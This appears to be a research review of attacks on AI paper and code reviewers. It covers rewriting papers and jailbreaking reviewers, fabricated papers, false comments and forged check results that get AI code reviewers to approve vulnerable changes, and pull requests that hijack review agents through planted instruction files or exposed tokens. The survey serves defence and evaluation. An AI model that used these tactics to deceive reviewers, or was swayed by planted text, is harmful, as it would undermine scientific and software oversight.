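Authors can have a model rewrite the whole paper, not just the abstract. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model the source files of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, along with an AI review of each, and asked it to rewrite each paper once in full. This cost about 25 cents a paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points across 24 combinations of prompts and models. The average doesn't measure rewording alone, because in a quarter of the combinations the prompt told the rewriting model to jailbreak the reviewer, meaning to trick it into breaking its rules.

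In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) got larger gains by using the AI reviewer's criticisms to revise papers over up to eight rounds. They started with more than 500 unpublished preprints. Their system could change a paper's framing, discussion and structure, but not its experiments, figures, equations or numerical results.

| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
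|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point, this study's definition of success. Scores from repeated reviews of the same paper differed far less than that, so luck explains little of the gain. But with both Claude models, the average paper still scored below 6, a borderline acceptance. Papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as testing on only one dataset, tended to stop improving at around 5.0 to 5.5. When a different model reviewed a subset of the finished papers, the average gain fell from 1.42 to 0.88 points.

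Polishing sentences and tidying tables did little. Revisions were more likely to succeed if they changed how the paper compared itself with earlier work or expanded the discussion of its existing results. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* reports a similar pattern from 4,200 rewritten papers and more than 42,000 AI reviews. The framing of the evidence and the claims of novelty affected scores most, while technical vocabulary and complex language mattered much less. The hospital paper would therefore probably gain more from changing how it presents its evidence than from adding jargon. Altering only the figures also changed the scores in PaperGuard, a benchmark described in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026).

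Yang and colleagues also found that revising a paper increased AI reviewers' praise more reliably than it reduced their criticism. The reviews became more positive about the paper's strengths in 86.1% of revision rounds, but harsher about its weaknesses in 31.6%. The criticism became harsher even in about one in six of the rounds that raised the score.

In one example, an AI reviewer gave a paper a 3, partly because its authors had tested their method on only two datasets. The revised paper called the same two datasets complementary. The new review repeated this description as a strength, criticised the narrow testing more mildly, and gave the paper a 6.

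### Where does honest editing end?

Much of this is ordinary editing. In the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the instructions for the most successful style told the model to be accurate, avoid hype and add nothing that the paper doesn't support, which is advice a supervisor might give a student. Baumann and colleagues point out that authors can openly have a model rewrite their paper without breaking any current conference policy. ICML even offered authors AI feedback on their papers before its 2026 deadline.

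A rewritten paper that is clearer should get a higher score for presentation, but better writing doesn't justify a higher score for soundness when the experiments are the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed that human experts would rate the original and rewritten versions about equally, but didn't test this. Rewriting also didn't always improve the papers, since Baumann and colleagues found that some of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the results didn't support.

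Good writing also sways human reviewers, but Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers have different biases, which partly cancel out when a conference combines several reviews. AI reviewers tend to have the same biases as each other, so one rewrite can raise the scores from several models. Widespread rewriting could also make papers more alike. The average similarity between the 60 papers' abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5% after rewriting.

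A more useful test is whether the new text misleads the reader. Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and they judged that only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. The methods and experiments hardly differed, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97 out of 2 for similarity. A paper's claims are part of its science, so about a third of the revisions seem to have changed more than the presentation. The researchers, however, take the results as evidence that the science stayed the same.

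Some of the changes their system could make were plainly misleading, such as deleting an admission that the experiments were insufficient or presenting an omission as a deliberate choice. In the example with the two datasets, the AI reviewer had also complained about a missing comparison. The revision claimed that the comparison was impractical and explained why, although the authors had simply never done the comparison.

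Suppose the hospital paper used one hospital's records because the researchers had access to no others. They would be editing if they stated this more clearly, concealing it if they deleted it, and fabricating a reason if they wrote that they chose a single hospital to keep the records consistent.

An editor who sees only the final text can't tell these cases apart, because the text doesn't show what the authors considered or what they admitted in an earlier draft. Yang and colleagues conclude that no text filter can separate good writing from manipulation. They recommend testing an AI reviewer on reworded papers before using it, and having it score the methods and results before it judges the writing. Conferences can do both without accusing any author.

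### Papers about research that never happened

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested AI reviewers on papers whose evidence was entirely invented. They had GPT-5 write complete papers on AI topics, with citations, made-up data and figures produced from that data. The papers contained no injected instructions. GPT-5 got no feedback from the reviewers, so the attack did not adapt to their responses.

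Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper, and the system averaged their overall scores. Because AI reviewers are often lenient, the researchers ran the same models on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to decide which scores should count as acceptance. A threshold of 7 gave the acceptance rate closest to ICLR's own rate of 31.73%. They also used a lower threshold of 6.67, because they estimated that real papers scoring at least that much had a 50% or better chance of acceptance.

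GPT-5 used five ways of making the papers convincing, first separately and then all together.

| What made the paper look convincing | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
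| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The study's summary gives the 82% figure, which uses the lower threshold. The threshold of 7 allows a fairer comparison with real papers, whose acceptance rate at that threshold is known. At 7, the AI reviewers accepted invented papers with very large improvements about twice as often as real submissions. They accepted invented papers with selective comparisons about as often as real ones, though they should have accepted none.

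The acceptance rates are sensitive to the threshold. Moving it between 7 and 6.67 changes the acceptance rate by 15 to 18 percentage points, even though with three reviewers that gap is equivalent to one reviewer taking off one point.

The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. A person can't tell from a well-made table whether an experiment took place either. But an expert might find a huge improvement suspicious, while these AI reviewers accepted the papers with the largest reported improvements most often.

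### Doubting a paper and accepting it anyway

The AI reviewers raised concerns about many of the papers but often gave them high scores anyway. The model o3 raised most of the concerns, yet it gave acceptance-level scores to 26 to 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the type of paper. For o4-mini, the share was 100% for three of the six types, but it flagged at most 8.2% of the papers of any type, so its percentages come from very few reviews.

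An editor who looked only at the scores would miss these warnings. Jiang and colleagues recommend not accepting a paper with an integrity concern unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. That would stop a high score from outweighing a serious doubt, but it would also delay honest papers flagged by mistake.

The researchers also explicitly asked the reviewers to check for fabricated or unsupported content in a new set of 100 papers, half of them real ICLR submissions and half invented. With the check, the share of papers that drew at least one integrity concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share accepted at the threshold of 7 also rose, from 28% to 44%. These totals combine real and invented papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

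### How many flags would be correct?

As part of this check, each model had to label every paper as either supported or at risk of fabrication. When o3 did this while reviewing, it caught 81.6% of the invented papers but also flagged 44.9% of the real ones. The labels' usefulness depends on how common invented papers are. They made up half of the test set, surely far more than at a real conference.

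If a conference received 1,000 papers and 50 of them (5%) were fabricated, o3 would catch about 41 of the fabricated papers at these rates. It would also flag about 427 of the 950 sound ones. Only about 9% of its flags (41 of 468) would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of papers that are fabricated, *d* the share of those that the model catches, and *f* the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags, then:

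share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A flag from o3 would therefore raise the probability that a paper is fabricated from 5% to only 9%. Without a flag, the probability would fall to just under 2%. About nine of the 50 fabricated papers would go unflagged.

Most of the other tests were worse. The researchers also had each model do the check without writing a review. The last column shows the same calculation for every test.

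| Model and task | Invented papers caught | Real papers flagged | Correct flags if 5% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 9% |
| o3, check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 6% |
| o4-mini, review and check | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, review and check | 0% | 0% | no flags |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 10% |

With the check alone, o4-mini flagged real papers more often than invented ones, so a flag from it would be slight evidence that a paper was real. GPT-4.1 had the highest share of correct flags, but it missed three quarters of the invented papers.

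The 5% is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of submissions is fabricated. If the true share were 1%, fewer than 2% of o3's flags would be correct. If it were 20%, about 31% would be. At 5%, half of the flags would be correct only if o3 flagged about 4% of sound papers while catching as many fabricated ones as it does now.

At a conference the size of AAAI-26, o3 would wrongly flag about 9,800 sound papers, while PhantomLint, the program that looks for hidden instructions, would wrongly flag about 21. Someone would have to investigate each flagged paper, and each flag would cast suspicion on the paper's authors. Jiang and colleagues warn that people writing in a second language might be flagged more often, because a detector can wrongly treat an unusual style as a sign of fraud.

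The percentages for o3's review and check match 40 of 49 invented papers and 22 of 49 real ones. With so few papers, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 59%, which would make 7 to 12% of the flags correct. Some of the false alarms may also have been fair criticism, because the check covered fabricated claims and also unsupported ones, which real submissions can contain. But the invented papers were entirely machine-written, and a real study with a few altered numbers might be harder to catch.

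All three reviewing models date from spring 2025 and are older than GPT-5, which wrote the papers. The leading models of late 2026 may be better at noticing invented results, but an author can also use them to invent more convincing ones.

### Why sanitisation doesn't help

Sanitisation, or cleaning suspect content out of a submission, works against some hidden text, but a filter can't detect that a table of results is invented. The table is visible, reads the same in the page image and the extracted text, and contains no instruction. If the hospital paper included invented results from a second hospital, a filter strict enough to delete them would also delete real results in other papers.

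Kaneko found that paraphrasing each submission before the AI reviewer reads it partly undoes the effect of tuned wording, presumably because it replaces the phrases chosen for the attack. But a good paraphrase preserves the paper's factual claims, including false ones such as an invented accuracy of 0.91.

An AI reviewer that sees only the paper can check whether its numbers are consistent, but a careful fabricator will make sure they are. Someone has to ask the second hospital or examine the original data to find out whether the hospital ever took part. Other fabrications are easier to expose, such as the nonexistent citations found in NeurIPS 2025 papers, because anyone can check whether a citation exists. A misleading description of a code change is even easier to check, at least in principle, because the code comes with it.

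## Do false comments, descriptions and test records fool AI code reviewers?

Comments in source code are notes for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program, and a pull request's description isn't part of the program. Neither can make a change safe or unsafe, so an AI code reviewer could in theory ignore both and judge only the code.

An AI reviewer that ignored comments and descriptions would lose useful information. Without a description of what the author meant to do, the reviewer may not notice that the code does something else. A comment that another part of the program has already checked a value may prevent a false alarm. But a dishonest author can make false statements of the same kind, for example by describing the removal of the check for expired sessions as a harmless simplification.

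Studies seem to disagree on whether false comments and descriptions fool AI code reviewers, but most of the disagreement disappears when fixed attacks are considered separately from adaptive ones. One study from February 2026 found that false comments made no significant difference. In another, false descriptions and comments got an AI code reviewer to approve 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit).

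### Fixed comments on short programs

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability. Each program came in versions that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, another had accurate comments that pointed out the flaw, and another had comments falsely stating that a security team had approved the code. Eight models then looked for vulnerabilities.

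| Model | Found without comments | Found with false comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
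| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The false comments had no statistically significant effect on any of the eight models. With the comments, the models missed a total of 48 vulnerabilities that they had found without them, and found 53 that they had previously missed. DeepSeek Chat changed its verdict on six programs, five of them in the same direction. If the comments had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time, so this is no evidence of an effect.

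The test could have failed to detect a small effect. If false comments had made a model miss five more vulnerabilities and find no new ones, the result would still have fallen just short of statistical significance. Individual comments also misled some models, since three missed the same vulnerability when they read the same false comment. Prompting the five commercial models to treat all comments as untrusted reduced their total of newly missed vulnerabilities from 14 to 4.

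More elaborate deceptions, such as detailed records of a security review that never happened, worked no better. Thornton tried them on only 30 of the programs, which happened to be easier than the rest and included none in Java.

Thornton contrasts these results with Keuper's experiment, in which a single sentence could decide a paper's rating. A plausible explanation is that a model can check a claim about code against the code itself, while a paper's merit is partly a matter of opinion. However, Thornton didn't test adaptive attacks.

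### Hints from static analysis

Thornton also tested four defences. The best was to run a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without executing it, and give its findings to the model to confirm or reject. The models then found 96.9% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 92.5% when they read false comments with no defence.

The test favoured this defence, because Thornton had made sure that static analysis could detect every vulnerability in the set. On real code, such tools miss some flaws and raise false alarms, and a model may waste time on the false alarms or rely too heavily on the tool. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, so a model that confirmed every hint would have got a perfect score. The scoring may also have favoured the defence, since it counted a vulnerability as found if the model's answer contained a suitable keyword, which a hint that names the flaw can supply.

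Thornton advises against removing comments before the review because doing so hurt weaker models. When Thornton removed the false comments, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, the same as its rate on programs that never had them. But that drop could easily be due to chance. The detection rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rose after removal, by about three and four percentage points respectively.

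It's also odd that removing false comments would make a model worse at finding vulnerabilities. Thornton raises the possibility that a comment denying a particular flaw draws the model's attention to it. Accurate comments should be a more direct test of whether comments help. DeepSeek Chat found 92% of the vulnerabilities with them, but some of those comments openly warned about the flaw, so the result is weak evidence of how much ordinary comments help.

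### Reassurance makes a model slower to raise an alarm

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) first varied the prompt instead of the submission. They gave six models 247 real files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Each model judged every file under five prompts. One was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a vulnerability, and two suggested or asserted that it had none.

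The strong "bug-free" prompt reduced detection on all six models, though the drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was small enough to be due to chance. The share of vulnerable files that GPT-4o-mini flagged fell from 97.2% to 3.6%.

These figures look like a collapse in ability, but under the neutral prompt the models also flagged nearly all the fixed files. A fairer measure adds the share of vulnerable files that a model flags to the share of fixed files that it clears, then subtracts 1. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that flags everything, or flags files at random, scores 0. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results were:

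- neutral prompt: 0.974 + 0.043 − 1 = 0.017
- strong "bug-free" prompt: 0.755 + 0.451 − 1 = 0.206

With the neutral prompt, the model could barely distinguish vulnerable files from fixed ones. With the reassuring prompt, it missed more vulnerabilities because a file had to look more suspicious before the model flagged it, but it distinguished the two groups better. By the same calculation, all six models distinguished the groups better with the reassuring prompt.

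These scores probably understate the models' ability, because they count flags on fixed files as false alarms even though some of those files had other real defects. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 such flags and found that about 25% pointed to a real bug unrelated to the one developers had fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%.

Many of the apparent successes were luck. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the actual vulnerability in only 42.4% of the vulnerable files it flagged under the neutral prompt, compared with 58.5% under the strong "bug-free" prompt. Multiplying each share by the detection rate shows that the model correctly identified about 41% of all the vulnerabilities under the neutral prompt and 44% under the "bug-free" prompt. The "bug-free" prompt therefore mostly removed flags on vulnerable files where the model had not named the actual vulnerability.

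A higher threshold can still help an attacker, who only needs the reviewer to miss one particular flaw. The threshold can also rise so far that the reviewer becomes useless. Under the strong "bug-free" prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified only eight of the 247 vulnerabilities.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in eight models given other kinds of context, such as the programmer's reputation or the result of an earlier scan. Across 48 comparisons on C and C++ code, each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra percentage point of false alarms, so the models were flagging more code without getting better at judging it.

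The context mattered most for flaws that a model can find only by following the program through several steps. The author's reputation changed detection of these by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for flaws with a recognisable pattern. This may partly explain why Thornton's false comments had so little effect. Thornton's programs were short and static analysis could detect every flaw, so the models were probably confident in most of their verdicts. Thornton also tested only vulnerable programs, so the results don't measure how readily the models flagged safe code.

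### Claims that tests and scans passed

Shahriar and colleagues then attacked a simulated code reviewer by forging the information accompanying a code change. They attributed the change to a respected developer, added a remark about the problems false alarms cause, and listed security checks that the code had supposedly passed. They used the same fixed text on every model. The table shows how many correct detections the attack overturned in six of the eight models.

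| Model | False check results only | All three | All three, with a strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 67.4% | 97.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52.7% | 92.6% | 49.3% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 49.4% | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9% | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 33.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.0% | 15.8% | 24.6% |

A fixed attack can therefore work, at least on some models. The warning told the model that the submitter may have written the surrounding text and that the text could be misleading. It largely protected GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made the attack more successful on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

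The highest rates are partly due to the models' poor judgement before the attack. In the study's main experiments, half of the C and C++ code was vulnerable, and only about half of the models' flags were correct, roughly the same as random flagging. Many of the detections that the attack overturned were probably lucky guesses, so the models may not have recognised those flaws in the first place.

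In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of fixed descriptions by presenting 150 code changes that reintroduce known vulnerabilities in 15 ways each. Some descriptions cited passing tests as proof of safety, and others presented superficial tests as thorough coverage of the change. At least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, approved 1,062 of the 2,250 resulting pull requests, or 47%. This figure doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed, because small models also miss vulnerabilities when nobody is trying to deceive them.

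The two models approved changes most often when the description claimed an earlier approval, a bug fix or a favourable expert assessment. Claims of routine tidying worked least often, and the models caught most of those changes. A reviewer can check such a claim by reading the change, but an earlier approval is hard to confirm from inside the repository.

Melo and colleagues kept the 1,062 approved pull requests as a harder test for eight reviewers. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rejected for the right reason more than 80% of those with database or code injection flaws. For flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, the rates were only 30% and 20%. The reviewers' instructions didn't mention security, so a reviewer told to look for vulnerabilities might do better.

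### Descriptions written for one reviewer

In their main experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues tested two real products, CodeRabbit and Anthropic's Claude Code. They wrote pull requests that undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. CodeRabbit accepted the other three because of a bug in the product, which the researchers reported to the company.

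They first ran 264 tests of fixed templates that claimed authority or correctness. A template turned a rejection into an approval in only one test, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews. Some claims backfired. In one review, Claude Code wrote that real security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in code comments.

They then had a model write a description, comments and a commit message (the short note developers attach when they save a change) for each specific change. If the reviewer rejected the change, the model read the review and revised the text, up to ten times. The first version succeeded in 15 of the 33 cases, and revisions brought the total to 32 (97%). The attack success rate, which excludes the four cases that also got through with a bare description, is 28 of 29 (97%).

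The only failure involved a command that runs text as program code. CodeRabbit flagged it every time, whatever the text around it claimed.

Luck alone does not explain the successes. Claude Code accepted the successful pull requests again in 76% of repeat reviews, and CodeRabbit in 66%. When the researchers resubmitted the rejected bare versions ten times each, Claude Code accepted 4% of them and CodeRabbit 8%. The researchers also generated ten new descriptions for each of the 17 cases that had needed revision, without showing the model any reviews. At least one of the ten was accepted in only seven cases, so the feedback helped. Each round cost less than two dollars.

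Reading more of the project didn't always protect the reviewer. CodeRabbit sometimes checked a claim by searching the code for particular words, which can appear in comments as well as in working code. A reviewer that relies on such a search needs to check that the match is code the program runs.

Withholding the author's text from the reviewer was an effective defence:

| What the reviewer didn't see | Claude Code accepted | CodeRabbit accepted |
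|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description, commit message and comments | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

With everything withheld, the reviewers accepted only the four pull requests they had accepted with a bare description. Hiding only the description was much less effective on CodeRabbit, because the commit message or comments could mislead it just as well.

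The experiment didn't measure what honest authors would lose if the reviewer couldn't see their text. Without the description, a reviewer can't tell whether a change does what its author intended. One compromise would be to hide the author's text during a security review and show it in a separate review of everything else.

### Four defences against false comments

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, July 2026) reported that adaptive false comments overturned over 90% of the correct findings of each of four vulnerability detectors. A fixed comment that just said the code was safe overturned 2.6% to 17.3%. Forged analysis reports misled the detectors more often than forged test logs did.

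Two of the detectors, OpenVul and VulnLLM-R, are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG uses GPT-4o-mini and compares the code with past vulnerabilities. VulTrial uses several copies of GPT-4o that debate whether the code is vulnerable.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested four defences. The first told the detector to distrust all comments and judge only the code. The second also required it to analyse the code first, and to change its conclusion only if it found a real mistake in that analysis. In the third, a separate call to the model analysed the code without comments, and the detector received this analysis before it saw the comments. In the fourth, another model removed every comment it couldn't confirm from the visible code.

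| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Code analysis first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Comment filter | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The first four rows show the attack success rate after the attacker had up to five rounds to adapt. The two instruction-based defences helped Vul-RAG but hardly affected the other detectors. The detectors often described a comment as untrusted, but some later repeated its claim as fact in their reasoning.

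The separate analysis stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R but almost none on VulTrial. In VulTrial's debate, one participant defends the code, and it could use the false comment to argue against the separate analysis. A separate analysis is therefore useful only if later steps that read the comments can't easily overrule it.

The comment filter has by far the lowest numbers, but they aren't directly comparable with the others. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested it on the strongest comments from the earlier attacks, and less than 3% evaded it. They didn't let the attacker adapt to the filter. The filter is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker who knows about it could try to write false comments that the code appears to confirm.

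The filter may also remove honest comments. A note that another file has already checked a value might be true and useful, but the filter would delete it if that file wasn't visible. It would keep comments that repeat what the code shows, which the reviewer needs least.

### Newer reviewers resist false text better

All four of those detectors use small or older models. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same types of attack on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. It used 159 known vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit, and gave the attacker up to five attempts. An attack succeeded only if the reviewer approved the change and the approved code was still exploitable.

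| What the attacker used | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed descriptions | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Revised comments | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Revised title and description | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Revised code | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Revised code, description and replies | 44.0% | not tested |

Revised descriptions succeeded in nearly every case in the earlier study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. The limit of five attempts doesn't explain the difference for Claude Code, because all 17 of its approvals in that earlier study came within four revisions. Gong and colleagues used newer models, let the reviewers run code and told them to inspect every changed part. Any of these could have made the reviewers harder to fool, and their study doesn't separate the effects.

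The attacker did better by changing the code to fix the problem the reviewer had reported while leaving another way to exploit the vulnerability. The reviewer then confirmed that the reported problem was gone and approved the change.

False text helped attackers more when combined with such partial repairs. Being able to revise the description or reply to the reviewer made no significant difference by itself, but together they raised the number of successes on Claude Sonnet 5 from 33 to 70. In one case, the attacker genuinely protected one part of the code but falsely claimed that this also protected another part, and the reviewer didn't check the claim.

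Detailed feedback helped the attacker. When the attacker learned only whether the reviewer had approved the change, 11.9% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, and 20.8% succeeded when it also got the location and an explanation of the problem. Gong and colleagues suggest withholding these details once a security problem appears, but honest authors need them too. In earlier research that the study cites, explanations raised the share of rejected patches that coding agents repaired from 8% to 21%.

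The researchers then repeated the 33 successful code attacks against stricter or more capable reviewers, again letting the attacker adapt. A reviewer told to check whether the root cause was gone caught 23. One told to re-examine the whole change in every round caught 22, one required to use static analysis caught 20, and the more capable Claude Fable 5.1, with the ordinary instructions, caught 18. All four reviewers approved the developers' genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities.

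These counts probably overstate the benefit of the stricter reviews. The ordinary reviewer had approved all 33 attacks, but the researchers didn't run it on them again, and it might have caught some on a second attempt. The static analysis result is still a useful check on Thornton's 96.9%, because nobody had chosen these vulnerabilities for being easy to detect with static analysis.

### Notes to AI in real scripts

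Some people already use false comments outside experiments. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts the company found in March 2026 on its service for running customers' code. Some users were running tools that route internet traffic through the service. One script contained thousands of lines of notes in which the writer repeatedly assured AI systems, in several languages, that the code was harmless.

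Cloudflare then added similar notes to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive, and had seven models judge them in 18,400 calls. Without the added notes, the models detected an average of 67.3% of the scripts. The rate fell to 53.3% when the notes made up less than 1% of the file and rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few notes can make a model more likely to treat a script as safe, while many make it more likely to treat the script as a threat.

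File size may explain much of this pattern. A few notes make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models missed most large malicious scripts with or without notes. They detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. Cloudflare doesn't appear to have held file size constant when comparing files by their share of notes. There is better evidence that notes affected one of the cheaper models, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67% when the scripts contained up to 20 notes.

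Hiding malicious code in a large file was therefore more effective than lying about it. An attacker can bury a few harmful lines in a large, legitimate software library, which leaves the model with too much to read, and removing comments doesn't solve that problem.

Given very large numbers of notes, some of the more capable models returned garbled text or refusals instead of answering in the required format. A system that blocks code only on a clear "malicious" verdict might then let the script through, so it should treat a missing verdict as a reason to stop.

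The language of the notes also affected some verdicts. The share of scripts one model flagged rose by 14 percentage points when the notes were in Russian, and other models flagged more when they were in Chinese or Arabic. All the scripts in this test were malicious, but the same bias could cause false alarms for honest developers who write comments in those languages.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code, while Thornton recommends keeping them. Cloudflare's job is different from Thornton's because it looks for abuse in scripts from strangers, where the same person may have written both the malicious code and the comments. Comments are more useful to a company reviewing its own employees' code, because most of those comments are honest.

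### Invented vulnerability reports

People also send software projects false reports of vulnerabilities, often hoping to collect a bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. A convincing false report may include a plausible explanation, an error log and a suggested fix.

The best-known case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), about 15% of the vulnerability reports it received used to be valid, but in 2025 only 5% were, and the number of reports reached a record. The maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from about seven. Special submission forms, AI-text detection and reputation systems didn't solve the problem, and curl stopped paying bounties in early 2026.

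Most of the bad reports were obvious hallucinations, in which a model had made up the flaw. The sender may have believed the report or not checked it. Either way, the maintainers have to investigate a flaw that doesn't exist.

Reports have improved since then. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, now spends hours a day on good ones, and Linux kernel maintainers also credit language models with better reports. But some programmes are still flooded with bad ones. Google paused submissions of product vulnerabilities to its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026, and a BleepingComputer headline cited in *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) linked the decision to a surge in AI spam.

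Better writing makes the remaining false reports harder to recognise. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that a well-written report used to suggest careful work, but anyone can now produce one with a model. The survey also notes that developers often fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, and that a model can turn such a fix into a report of a supposedly new flaw. A maintainer who searches public records may find nothing that contradicts the report.

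*Copilot or Culprit?* examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that maintainers increasingly use AI to investigate code and recommend fixes. The maintainers of curl also use such tools. A false bug report could mislead a maintainer's AI system into confirming the invented flaw or changing working code to fix it. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment by Przymus and colleagues in which crafted bug reports led an automated repair system to write insecure patches.

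None of this research measures how often an invented report convinces an AI judge. The experiments with false descriptions suggest that a judge shouldn't treat supporting detail as a reason to accept a report, since a model can generate any amount of it. A maintainer can settle many cases by asking the sender for a way to reproduce the flaw and then running it.

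## Can a code submission take control of the review process?

A pull request can mislead an AI code reviewer with a false description of the change, and it can also interfere with the review itself. The reviewer loads files from the submission while holding the project's credentials, and it can sometimes merge code. An attacker may therefore be able to replace the reviewer's instructions, steal its credentials, or make it treat the review as already done.

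### What happens when a pull request arrives

Many projects run AI reviewers through GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows in response to project events. If a stranger submits the login change from earlier, which removes the check for expired sessions, the submitted material can affect every step of the review.

The pull request triggers the workflow, which often copies the request's title and description straight into the agent's prompt. GitHub's ordinary pull request trigger withholds the project's stored secrets when the change comes from an outsider's copy of the project. An alternative trigger makes the secrets available, so projects that want fully automated review of outside contributions may choose it.

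The workflow then loads the project onto a temporary computer, usually with the proposed change applied, so every file the stranger added is there too.

Next, the agent looks in that copy for a file of standing instructions. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md and Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. Maintainers use these files to explain how their project works, and the agent treats their contents as instructions from its operator. If the stranger added or edited one, the agent loads the stranger's version.

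The agent also has credentials, typically a GitHub token for acting on the project and a key for the AI service. By default, the standard step that loads the project writes the token to a file in the project copy, where an agent that can read files may find it.

Finally, the agent posts its review. Some agents can also run commands, edit files or merge the change, and sometimes a script acts on the agent's answer. In OpenAI's Codex project, for example, an agent chose labels for new issues and a script applied them. An attacker can then influence what the script does just by influencing the agent's answer.

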